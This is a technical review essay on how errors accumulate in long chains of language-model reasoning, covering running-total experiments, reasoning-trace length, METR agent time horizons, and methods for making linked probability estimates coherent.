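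They tested four sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, with 100 runs each. The models had to reply with only the total and no written reasoning. All but the smallest model of each family got the first turn right almost every time. Yet the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Its average accuracy over those 15 turns was therefore below about 95.5%, so it must have become less reliable soon after the first turn.

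When Sinha and colleagues asked only for a word's number, or only for the sum of two numbers, the models stayed almost perfect over long runs. Accuracy fell slowly when the researchers supplied the numbers and the models only had to keep a running total, and it fell faster when the models also had to look up the numbers. An error rate measured on isolated steps can therefore greatly underestimate the error rate of the same steps in a chain.

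Some of the recorded mistakes are only formatting errors. Sinha and colleagues put such failures at around 10%, and higher for Qwen3-8B, which sometimes wrote out the whole sum instead of just the result. They conclude that format isn't the main cause of failure, but 10% is not negligible in a task where a 1% error rate already matters.

### Do mistakes cause more mistakes?

The share of correct turns also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. So the fall reflects new mistakes, not just old ones carried forward.

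They considered two explanations. A longer conversation may be harder to process whatever it contains, or models may imitate their own mistakes. Language models learn to predict how a text will continue, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with another.

To separate the effect of conversation length from that of earlier errors, the researchers replaced a model's earlier replies with ones they had written, controlling the share of wrong totals, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even after a history without errors, accuracy was lower than at the start, which suggests that length itself reduced accuracy. It fell further as the share of errors rose. Three much larger models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they too became less accurate when the history contained more errors.

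This is strong evidence that earlier errors cause later ones, because the researchers chose the errors instead of waiting for the models to make them. It doesn't explain why runs first go wrong, because a model that hasn't yet made a mistake has none of its own to imitate. If a task needs every step to be right, success depends on accuracy after an error-free history. The harm from earlier errors matters for tasks that can survive a few mistakes, because one mistake tends to lead to more.

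The running total carries old errors forward unchanged, but the rate of new errors increases. A formula with a fixed error per step leaves out this increase.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for the same pattern in failed runs from three tests of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps. They judged that earlier errors had led to later ones in roughly 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures on the three tests. This evidence is weaker, since an agent may repeat a mistake simply because it was never able to identify the right action.

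### What written reasoning changes

Earlier mistakes stopped hurting the Qwen3 models' accuracy when the models wrote a reasoning trace before each reply. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier total was wrong. Gemma 3 models, which had no special training in step-by-step reasoning, still did worse after a history with errors, even when asked to reason that way.

Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, may have made the Qwen3 models less likely to continue a text in its existing style. Second, the traces didn't refer back to earlier answers. It is unclear how the second reason fits the scoring, because a model that re-added all the numbers instead of building on a wrong total would reach the true total, which would count as a mistake under the paper's definition of a correct turn.

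Written reasoning also let models complete many more steps in a single reply. Sinha and colleagues named many words at once and searched for the largest number that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even the largest models could not get beyond six. With it, the results were:

| Model | Steps at 80% success | Constant error rate that would produce this |
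| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

All four models date from 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of what current models can do. The figures are also rough, because Sinha and colleagues ran each model only 20 to 50 times. With so few runs, a measured success rate of 80% has a standard error of six to nine percentage points. The last column comes from the formula for a constant error rate, which the experiment doesn't test because it gives only one length per model.

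A model's error rate can depend on how a chain is divided into turns, as well as on the number of steps. When the researchers divided the same number of additions into turns of different sizes, Qwen3-32B did worse with many small turns, while Gemma 3 12B did best with very small or very large ones.

### Is there a maximum depth of reasoning?

Guo (2026) proposes a more pessimistic theory in a doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon*. Guo claims to prove that accuracy has a ceiling beyond a critical depth of reasoning. This depth supposedly depends only on the network's width and number of layers, so training cannot change it. Guo reports critical depths between 19 and 31 for twelve network designs and says that accuracy falls faster than exponentially beyond them. Since a constant error rate produces an exponential fall, a faster one requires each step to become less reliable as the chain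 grows, even if every earlier step was right.

Something like this happened in the running-total task without written reasoning. But the same task shows that the number of steps a model can complete isn't fixed by its layers and width. DeepSeek-V3 failed to add four numbers in one reply, while R1, its reasoning version, added more than 100.

Addition alone is not a fair test of a limit on depth, because a network can in principle add many numbers in parallel, so a hundred additions may require far fewer than a hundred steps of depth. Sinha and colleagues repeated the experiment with products of 2 × 2 matrices, which computer scientists generally believe do not allow this shortcut. No model could multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but the models multiplied substantially longer chains when they wrote out their reasoning.

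A model can write each intermediate result in its trace and start the next step from there, so a limit on depth would restrict long traces only if it still applied even when the model does this. Guo applies the limit to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and uses it to explain why systems with access to tools outperform them on software tasks. But tools can help for many reasons unrelated to depth. Guo also reports that training models on traces of the best length recovered less than four percentage points of accuracy. That result is compatible with a ceiling, but other kinds of training might recover more.

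### Writing more about the same problem

In these experiments, a longer chain meant a larger task, but a model can also write a longer trace for a task of the same size. If every additional word carried the same risk of error, longer traces would always be less accurate.

To test this idea, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Valley*, trained models on 8,000 long reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, then gave them 400 arithmetic problems of 5 to 15 operations each. After training, Qwen2.5-7B's average answer grew from about 600 to 3,600 tokens, and its accuracy fell by 30%. The longer answers often repeated equations and proposed alternative solutions but still contained arithmetic errors.

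Luo and colleagues conclude that longer answers accumulate more mistakes. However, they lengthened the answers by retraining the model, and the retraining may have harmed its arithmetic in other ways. When they trained it on more traces, accuracy recovered and the answers became shorter, so accuracy and length may both depend on how well the model had learned the new style. On standard mathematics tests, the larger Qwen2.5-14B scored 50% before this training, 45% after 8,000 traces and 66% after 32,000, although its answers still averaged 4,000 tokens at that point. Some very small models had still not regained their original accuracy after 220,000 traces.

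*CRISP* (2026) describes the opposite experiment, which shortens the traces. Its method first instructs a model to be concise and then trains it to behave that way without the instruction. The paper explains the results by applying the formula for a constant error rate to tokens. If each token independently introduces an error with probability p, removing tokens must improve accuracy. For Qwen3-14B on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the paper assumes that p is 1 in 10,000 and calculates a relative gain of about 26%. That gain is impossible, because the model already solved 93% of the problems and would have to reach 117%.

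A smaller p avoids this. At the highest value the data allow, every wrong answer would come from a token error, and accuracy after shortening would be the old accuracy raised to the power of the share of tokens that remain. The table compares this prediction with the results under the stricter of two conciseness instructions. AIME 2025 is a set of 30 harder competition problems.

| Model and test | Tokens removed | Accuracy before | Predicted after | Measured after |
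| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 56% | 93.0% | 96.9% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 57% | 95.7% | 98.1% | 95.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MATH-500 | 32% | 71.3% | 79.3% | 82.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2025 | 32% | 69.2% | 77.9% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 28% | 70.4% | 77.8% | 58.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, AIME 2025 | 7% | 25.0% | 27.6% | 27.1% |

The prediction is close for Qwen3-14B on the easier problems, but on the harder ones both Qwen3 models lost accuracy. No value of p can account for a loss, because the formula includes the risk of error from each token but not the useful work it may do. The evidence fits a simpler explanation, that easy problems can be solved in fewer steps but hard ones need most of theirs. When the researchers kept training Qwen3-8B with the milder instruction, its accuracy on the AIME 2024 problems held up until traces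 on MATH-500 were about half their original length, then fell to about 57%, from 76% before any training.

The paper also argues that its formula understates the benefit of shorter traces, since one false step leads to others. This doesn't follow, because under the formula the first error already makes the answer wrong, so further errors can't lower accuracy.

### Assigned lengths and uncertain answers

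The cleanest way to vary the length of a reasoning trace is to instruct the same model to write more or less. In *Free Energy Heuristics*, Bogdan (2026) gave seven models 45 questions under five instructions: answer directly, reason in at most three steps, about seven steps, or about fifteen steps, or reason with no limit. Each model answered every question five times under each instruction, for a total of 7,875 answers.

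Fourteen questions had definite answers, such as the result of a multiplication or the chance of drawing a heart from a deck. The other 31 concerned one-off forecasts, invented facts or strategic choices, and for these Bogdan counted only "cannot be determined" as correct. On these uncertain questions, accuracy was 77.1% for direct answers and fell to 66.5%, 64.7%, 64.4% and 62.1% as the instructions allowed more reasoning. The average loss from reasoning was 12.7 percentage points. Bogdan's statistical model, which allows for differences between questions and between AI models, estimates the loss at 17.3 points, with a 95% interval from 7.7 to 25.5. On the definite questions, the loss was only 1.7 points, which may be due to chance.

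Accuracy depended mainly on whether the models reasoned at all, which doesn't look like errors accumulating over steps. Most of the loss had already appeared at three steps, and going from three to fifteen lowered accuracy by only another two points. If the first three steps had each reduced accuracy by the same proportion and later steps had continued to do so, accuracy at fifteen steps would have been about 37% instead of 64.4%.

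The scoring also limits what the result shows. One of Bogdan's sample questions is whether trade within Africa will exceed 30% of all African trade by 2030. A model that considers the evidence and answers "no" may be making a reasonable forecast, but the scoring counts that answer as an error. Lower accuracy here means that models chose a definite answer more often, not necessarily that they made a mistake in their reasoning.

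The effect was clear in all three sizes of Qwen2.5. The effect was in the same direction in GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the evidence was too weak to establish it in either model alone. Mistral 7B showed no clear effect. In Phi-3.5, the smallest model, reasoning was less harmful on the uncertain questions than on the definite ones. Bogdan takes this to mean that reasoning helped Phi-3.5, but the model's accuracy on the definite questions fell by more than 20 points, which could produce the same difference. When the analysis let the effect of reasoning vary between questions, the probability that the overall effect was real fell to 0.935, just below the 0.95 threshold Bogdan had set in advance for the main test.

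In Bogdan's data, longer reasoning seemed to help on uncertain questions when the analysis used the number of steps that models chose to write. This comparison can be misleading about the effect of extra length, because models write more on some attempts than on others for reasons that also affect whether they succeed.

### From wrong steps to slightly wrong probabilities

The formula for a constant error rate can't be applied directly to chains of probability estimates, because a wrong step can ruin an answer, while a slightly wrong probability usually only shifts it. If a model gets 1% of steps wrong, half of its 69-step calculations contain a mistake. But if it multiplies 69 conditional probabilities that are each off by 1% of their value, the product is typically off by only about 8% if the errors are random, but by 50% if every estimate is too low.

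The formula does apply to gross errors. If a model misreads a question and answers 0.05 instead of 0.95, the product becomes 19 times smaller. With a 1% chance of this at each link, half of all 69-link chains would contain at least one misreading. This is a realistic concern, because a minority of large misses accounted for much of the average inconsistency in Potash's test. A model that is always slightly off can have the same average residual as one that is usually exact and occasionally far off, although long chains would affect the two very differently.

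Bogdan's result is harder to translate into changes in probability. When a model has to choose between "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined", a small change in its estimate can change its choice, so a loss of 12.7 points in such choices doesn't show how much the underlying probabilities moved.

Whether bad estimates cause further bad estimates probably depends on how a system asks for them. In Potash's test, each question had its own conversation, so a model could not imitate its earlier answers. It could do so in a system that collects all its estimates in one conversation. The method Sinha and colleagues used for totals would also work for probabilities. Researchers could write a conversation history in which every estimate is 0.05 too high, ask for the next one, and check whether it is also too high.

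## Records of long traces and long tasks

When researchers compare chains whose lengths they did not set, the effect of length is hard to separate from the effect of difficulty, because hard problems take more steps and also cause more mistakes. Suppose a model writes 2,000 words on each easy problem and solves 95% of them, and writes 10,000 words on each hard problem and solves 50%. With equal numbers of both, it solves 72.5% overall. Discarding every trace longer than 5,000 words raises accuracy on the remaining traces to 95%, although no attempt has improved and the hard problems may have needed traces that long.

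### Shorter attempts at the same problem

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, collected 6,000 traces from Qwen3-8B, 100 for each of the 60 problems in AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. On the 2024 problems, the median correct trace had 5,752 words and the median wrong one 14,898. They then discarded the traces above various lengths and calculated accuracy for the rest:

| Word limit | Traces removed (AIME 2024) | Accuracy (AIME 2024) |
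| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 73.2% |
| 12,000 | 29.9% | 80.6% |
| 10,000 | 38.6% | 82.9% |
| 8,000 | 49.9% | 71.9% |

The last two rows can't both give the share of remaining traces that are correct. If they did, 315 of the 1,842 traces left by a 10,000-word limit would be wrong, as would 422 of the 1,503 left by an 8,000-word limit. But a stricter limit only removes traces, so it can't increase the number of wrong ones. The score is probably an average over problems, with a problem counted as zero if it has no traces left. The scores at a 2,000-word limit, which removes 99.8% of all traces, fit this explanation. They are 10.0% and 6.7% for the two years, which are exactly three and two problems out of 30.

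If so, the drop at 8,000 words means that the model never finished some problems within that length, not that shorter traces are less accurate. Losing a hard problem entirely would lower this kind of average, so the average can rise at 12,000 words only if, on some problems, the shorter attempts were right more often than the longer ones.

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, found the same pattern with a more careful method. They had ten models answer 300 competition mathematics problems and 198 science questions 16 times each. To remove differences in difficulty between questions, they subtracted the question's average length and accuracy from each trace's, then correlated what was left. Shorter traces were still more accurate for most models, especially on the harder mathematics problems.

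Even this comparison doesn't show that length causes errors. A model that makes an error may write more because it detects a problem, in which case the error causes the length. The traces that Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi collected fit this explanation. They had Qwen3-8B itself score each line of a trace for backtracking, which means retracting or redoing earlier work. In the last twentieth of a trace, at least moderate backtracking appeared in 4 to 5% of lines in correct AIME 2024 traces and 21 to 25% of lines in wrong ones. Early backtracking didn't indicate failure, since correct traces typically reached their first moderate case after about 2,000 words and wrong ones after about 3,000. A model that is still backtracking at the end has probably not found a solution, whether or not its earlier errors have compounded.

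### Abandoned steps

Feng and colleagues found a better predictor of correctness than a trace's length. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each trace into a diagram of its steps and mark the branches that the model that wrote it had abandoned. The share of steps in these branches, which they call the failed-step fraction, was lower in correct traces for all ten models on both sets of questions. A failed step in this sense needn't contain a mistake, and a trace can reach a wrong answer without any failed steps.

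Feng and colleagues then used the fraction to choose one of 64 answers to each AIME 2025 problem, which raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 13 percentage points over a random choice. They count this as causal evidence, but it confirms only that the fraction predicts which traces are correct, because choosing among finished traces doesn't change them.

Their other test was an intervention on 80 wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. They cut each trace off just after an abandoned branch and had the model continue from that point eight times, with the branch left in place, deleted, or replaced by a short summary.

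| Model and branch | Correct with branch kept | Correct with branch deleted | Correct with summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, first branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, first branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, last branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the branch helped in every case, so a line of reasoning can harm later steps even after the model has abandoned it. This agrees with the running-total experiment, in which planted errors led to new ones. But Feng and colleagues edited only traces that had ended in a wrong answer, so the branches they deleted were more likely than usual to be harmful. In a successful trace, an abandoned branch may have ruled out a likely mistake, and deleting it could lower accuracy.

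### Long calculations on tax forms

Each line of a tax form depends on particular earlier lines, so the length of a calculation is easy to count. In *Law and Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models translate US tax forms into programs with one formula per line. Some lines depended on chains of up to 30 earlier steps. GPT-5.5's errors were concentrated in the longer chains, which Han and colleagues see as consistent with mistakes accumulating.

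Some accumulation of errors is unavoidable in this setting. A program doesn't make arithmetic slips, but a line is wrong if its own formula is wrong or if it uses a wrong value from an earlier line. Even if every formula were equally likely to be wrong, lines that depend on more formulas would fail more often, as the rule (1−ε)ⁿ predicts. Lines late in a form may also have more complicated instructions, so difficulty could explain part of the pattern too.

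One wrong formula can cause errors in many results. GPT-5.5's program for the 2024 tax year miscalculated the refund line, so every return with a refund was wrong. Although 91.4% of all lines were correct, only 35.3% of returns had no errors.

Errors also cluster when a model fills in the forms itself. Claude Opus 5.5 got 83.6% of lines and 40.0% of whole returns right. If lines failed independently, a return with only ten lines would be fully correct 17% of the time. One wrong line may cause errors in the lines that depend on it, or some returns may be harder than others, but the totals don't show how much each contributes.

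### A half-life for AI agents

METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, has the best-known records of long tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), it introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. The 80% horizon is the same measure for an 80% success rate. The time people take is a rough substitute for the number of steps in a task.

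Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human time. Its 50% horizon h is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay, and the probability of completing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/h). Setting this to 0.8 gives

t = h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32h

If each of three stretches has an 80% chance of success, the chance of completing all three is 0.8³ = 0.512, or about half. Ord argued that the pattern would arise if a task consisted of many subtasks and failing any of them meant failing the whole task. The pattern would also suggest that agents recover poorly from mistakes.

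The prediction was close for the best model in METR's original paper, but not for Anthropic's leading model of late 2025:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant rate | METR's 80% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |

In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A reanalysis of METR's data had fitted a curve that lets the failure rate change during a task, and the best fit for every model was a falling rate. The new curve didn't fully explain Claude Opus 4.5 either. With the typical shape Ord reports, its 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes. Ord was puzzled by the large gap between the model's two horizons and suggested that the data for any single model might be too noisy.

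### How the fitted curve sets the ratio

According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task, then fits one logistic curve to success against the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. Both the 50% and 80% horizons come from this curve. The fit relies on the assumption that each doubling of a task's length divides the odds of success by the same number. The odds are 4 to 1 at the 80% horizon and 1 to 1 at the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, the two horizons are about 3.4 doublings apart, so each doubling divides the odds by about 1.5. A few unexpected failures on short tasks or successes on long ones can flatten the curve and widen the gap between the horizons.

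With a constant failure rate, doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by more than 2. If all tasks had the same constant rate, the 80% horizon on METR's curve should therefore be more than a quarter of the 50% horizon, apart from noise. Claude Opus 4.5's ratio is 0.09, far below a quarter, so the curve's shape can't explain the gap by itself.

Other models come much closer. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) refitted the curve to METR's data. The resulting slopes imply ratios of 0.27 for OpenAI's o3 and 0.29 for GPT-5 on the original suite. On the newer suite, which METR introduced in January 2026, only one of 20 models had a ratio above 0.25.

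### Tasks of equal length and unequal difficulty

Low ratios can arise even if the failure rate is constant during each task. Suppose that half the tasks of every length are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 20 hours. On tasks of 21 minutes, the agent completes 62% of the hard ones and 99% of the easy ones, or about 80% overall. On tasks of 118 minutes, it completes 7% and 93%, or 50% overall. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is therefore 0.18. It is low because failures on the hard tasks soon bring overall success below 80%, while success on the easy ones keeps it from falling much below 50% for hours.

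Ord had mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao proves that whenever the ratio is a quarter or less, some mixture of constant failure rates reproduces METR's curve exactly. Failure rates that rise during each task can also produce the same curve. A good fit therefore can't show whether agents become more or less reliable as they work.

Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that all of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, whereas independent runs would do so in about 60%. This suggests that tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty, although runs can also agree because they share technical problems.

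Zhao bases a test on this agreement. If every task has a constant failure rate, two runs of an hour-long task both succeed exactly as often as a single run of a two-hour task. This holds in any mixture of easy and hard tasks, including the one above. The equivalent single task is longer than two hours if the rate falls during a task and shorter if it rises. For leading models, the typical equivalent was about 1.3 hours on the original suite and 1.4 hours on the newer one. On the original suite, the evidence favoured a rising rate for all five leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5, even when Zhao compared only runs that had started at different times.

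We would expect a rising rate if errors compounded, but Zhao is cautious about that interpretation. It assumes, among other things, that the mix of difficulties is the same at every task length, and it treats a two-hour task as a one-hour task that continues for another hour. Long tasks may instead contain harder steps, so that their difficulty for an AI system grows faster than the time people need. The result is also weaker on the newer suite. When Zhao used only tasks for which METR had timed people, the evidence was no longer clear for any of the ten leading models.

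More capable models don't make the question easier to settle. In May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks. Because this estimate is only a lower bound, it can't be used to calculate a ratio. The full title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

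### Outcomes without probability estimates

Records like these put an upper limit on how many of the tasks they cover could have failed because of inconsistency. If an agent completes half of its five-hour tasks, inconsistent estimates can have ruined at most the other half. But the records don't show how many of those failures inconsistency caused, because they contain results and no linked probabilities. Potash found no sign that residuals grew with the length of reasoning, but he could check this only because he had asked for several estimates that had to be consistent with one another.

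Suppose an agent edits four files and runs a slow test only if the probability that all four are correct is below 0.7. As in the vaccine example, it estimates 0.9 for each link but 0.75 when it estimates all four directly. It uses the direct estimate, skips the test and delivers a faulty program. Another agent has coherent but overconfident estimates of 0.93 for each file, which imply 0.748 for all four, so it also skips the test and delivers a faulty program. METR would record the same failure for both.

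To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask each agent for its linked estimates while it works. They could then rerun the task from the same point, replace the direct estimate with the product, and see whether the agent succeeds more often. The replacement would trigger the test for the first agent but change almost nothing for the second, whose estimates already agree.

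## Trials of ways to stop inconsistency from growing

The most direct remedy for linked answers that disagree is to change them until they agree. This guarantees that the changed answers are consistent with each other, so a trial has to test whether they are also more accurate and whether they still fit the answers the system did not change.

### Moving answers to the nearest coherent set

Suppose one part of a forecasting system gives the Republicans a 0.6 chance of winning an election, and another part gives the Democrats 0.6. If nobody else can win, the two numbers should sum to 1, but they sum to 1.2. Subtracting 0.1 from each gives 0.5 and 0.5, the nearest pair that sums to 1. Mathematicians call this kind of move to the nearest point of a set a projection. Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is about 0.14 in this example. When exactly one of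 a list of outcomes will happen, projection subtracts an equal share of the excess over 1 from every estimate, unless that would push one of them below 0.

Projection can't identify which answer was wrong, but it lowers the total squared error. If the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, the total is 0.10 before projection and 0.08 after it. The total falls by 0.02 whatever the true probabilities are, as long as they sum to 1. A single answer can still get worse. If the true probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, projection moves the Republicans' number away from the correct value.

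The total falls because the set of coherent answers is convex, which means the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Moving from outside a convex set to its nearest point brings you closer to every point in the set, including the truth.

The nearest point depends on how you measure distance. In the vaccine example, the smallest change by absolute amounts was to lower the direct answer to 0.656. If you add up the squared changes instead, the smallest total comes from spreading the correction, so the links rise from 0.9 to about 0.92 and the direct answer falls only from 0.75 to about 0.72. The clinic that books nurses at 70% would book them after the second repair but not after the first.

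### Coherent parts, incoherent whole

Some systems send each question to a different model and collect the answers. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) examines when such a system is coherent. If one model estimates only the Republicans' chance and another only the Democrats', neither model can be incoherent on its own, because any single number between 0 and 1 is a coherent answer. The two estimates can still conflict, because a rule links the questions and neither model receives both.

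Kotawala proves that making each model coherent guarantees a coherent whole only if the rules within each model's own questions imply all the rules between models. Four models could supply the four full-history conditionals for the vaccine plan without conflict, but a fifth that estimated the probability of the whole plan directly could contradict them.

The conflicts can be large. Kotawala asked four models about the largest stock-market launch of 2026 by an American AI start-up. Each model saw only one of four categories and estimated the chance that the company would belong to it. The answers were 0.39, 0.73, 0.67 and 0.71, which sum to 2.50 rather than 1. Projection subtracts about 0.374 from each, so the lowest falls from 0.39 to less than 0.02.

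Kotawala's main test used 469 groups of linked questions. Some paired a claim with its negation, some joined two claims with "and" or "or", and some listed outcomes of which exactly one would happen. Four smaller models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B) answered every question eight times. Kotawala averaged the eight answers, projected each model's averages so that they were coherent within the group, then picked a model at random for each question. Four random draws per group gave 1,876 combinations.

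| Relation between the questions | Combinations that were incoherent | Change in Brier score after projecting them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly one outcome happens | 94% | −0.0048 |
| Claim and negation | 66% | −0.0137 |
| Two claims and "A or B" | 43% | +0.0027 |
| Two claims and "A and B" | 33% | −0.0076 |

The Fréchet bounds would lead us to expect this order. The probabilities of a list of outcomes must sum to exactly 1, but the probability of "A and B" can take any value in a range, so small disagreements often stay within it. Projection slightly improved Brier scores (lower is better) for three of the four relations.

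Differences between the models explain only part of the inconsistency. When Kotawala replaced the four models with four separate runs of Claude Haiku 4.5, between 22% and 60% of the average distance from coherence remained, depending on the relation.

More capable models made the inconsistencies smaller but not less frequent. Kotawala repeated the test on the lists of outcomes with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. The average distance fell from 0.118 to 0.072, but 97.8% of the combinations were still incoherent. That percentage counts any distance above zero, and only 43% of the distances exceeded 0.05. GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning switched off, so the test doesn't show how coherent it can be at its best.

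### What the repair is worth to a bettor

Kotawala also measured how much projection helps someone who acts on the answers. A simulated bettor divided its money among the claims in each group in proportion to the system's answers. Over 1,770 bets, projecting the answers before betting raised its winnings by an average of 0.115 nats (units of the natural logarithm of money) per bet, or about 12%. This average counts the gain as zero on 518 bets because their groups did not have exactly one true claim. On the other 1,252, the average gain was 0.168 nats.

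Two other bettors made the answers coherent before betting. On the same 1,252 bets, projection gained them only 0.006 nats, which may be due to chance. An incoherent answer therefore does little harm if whoever uses it corrects it first.

Even the larger gain doesn't come entirely from coherence. Dividing money in proportion to the answers rescales them to sum to 1, so for a list of outcomes, where Kotawala found the largest gains, the bets are coherent with or without projection. Rescaling divides every answer by the same number, while projection subtracts the same amount from each. In the start-up example, rescaling gives the least likely category 16% of the money and projection gives it less than 2%. The gain on these bets therefore shows that projection produced better numbers than rescaling, not that coherent bets beat incoherent ones.

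### Asking the models to fix it

Kotawala compared projection with three remedies that leave the repair to language models:

| Remedy | Average distance before | Average distance after | Groups still above 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give each model web search results | 0.260 | 0.283 | 87% |
| Tell each model about the full list of outcomes | 0.260 | 0.066 | 53% |
| Have another model reconcile the answers | 0.214 | 0.028 | 15% |

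Kotawala concludes that all three methods fail. That seems right for web search, but the other two removed about 75% and 87% of the average distance. They still left many groups incoherent and made some worse, mostly ones that had been nearly coherent. The comparison also favours projection, as Kotawala acknowledges, because projection received the rules as explicit input, while the models had to infer them from text.

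Language models can do better when they can ask more questions. In another of Kotawala's tests, a frontier reasoning model could question the specialist models repeatedly before submitting a set of answers. None of its 200 sets was incoherent, but it needed about 6.7 calls per question, while projection needs one call and a millisecond of arithmetic. However, projection requires somebody to state the rules that link the questions, and an agent reasoning in free form may never write them down.

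### When projection makes answers less accurate

The Brier score got slightly worse for "or" questions, although the change may be due to chance. Kotawala attributes it to records in which the outcome of "A or B" didn't match the outcomes of A and B. The geometry supports this explanation, because any logically possible set of outcomes is a coherent set of answers of ones and zeros, and projection always moves the estimates closer to it. A group's score can get worse only if its recorded outcomes break the rule, for example if A is recorded as true and "A or B" as false.

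The same harm occurs when a system enforces a rule that doesn't hold. Suppose the Republicans have a 0.45 chance of winning an election, the Democrats 0.40 and an independent 0.15. If a system estimates the first two numbers correctly but assumes that only the two parties can win, projection will raise them to 0.525 and 0.475, adding an error of 0.075 to each.

Chains pose a further problem because they contain conditional probabilities, which Kotawala's groups do not. Suppose one model gives P(A) = 0.9, P(B | A) = 0.9 and P(A and B) = 0.81, and another gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. Both sets of answers are coherent, but their averages, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.53, are not, because 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49. The set of coherent answers therefore isn't convex, and the guarantee about total error no longer applies.

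Projecting a model's answers onto the nearest coherent values can move them further from the truth. If the true values of P(A), P(B given A) and P(A and B) are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.09, and a model answers 0.5, 0.5 and 0.10, the nearest coherent values are about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.20. The total squared error rises from 0.320 to 0.338, and the estimate of P(A and B), which was almost right, becomes more than double the true value. A system could avoid this by adjusting only unconditional probabilities and then dividing to get the conditionals, but dividing by a small probability can enlarge any remaining error.

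### Trading a model's answers against each other

Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, which adjusts each answer before giving it. It takes a question, writes related ones, such as its negation, and asks a model for the probability of each, including the original. It then treats these probabilities as market prices and calculates how they would change if a bettor traded to make the largest guaranteed profit. The new prices are coherent, and the forecaster gives the new price of the original question as its answer.

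Trading also moves the estimates to a nearby coherent set, but with a different measure of distance. For two wordings of the same question, it averages the log-odds of the two answers. If a model gives 0.89 to a claim and 0.01 to its negation, trading changes them to about 0.97 and 0.03, whereas projection would give 0.94 and 0.06.

A forecaster that repairs every answer in this way can still be inconsistent, even on the rule it uses to make the repairs. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a rewording of it, and 0.7 to a rewording of the rewording. The forecaster answers about 0.55 to the original question and 0.65 to the first rewording. These answers are still 0.10 apart because it compared the original question with the first rewording, but the first rewording with the second.

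Applying the forecaster to its own output can bring the answers closer together, but each round multiplies the number of calls. One round with all ten of the paper's checks takes 49 calls, so four nested rounds take nearly six million. Paleka and colleagues estimated that this would cost about $2,500 per question, even with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so they tested only a few versions, each built on that model and trading on one or two rules. The table gives the average guaranteed profit and the Brier score after four rounds on questions from news articles. Lower is better for both.

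| Check | No trading | Trades on negation | Trades on rewording | Trades on both | Trades on total probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negation | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| Rewording | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Chain rule, two links | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.040 |
| Chain rule, three links | 0.084 | 0.136 | 0.079 | 0.115 | 0.044 |
| Average of ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
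| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

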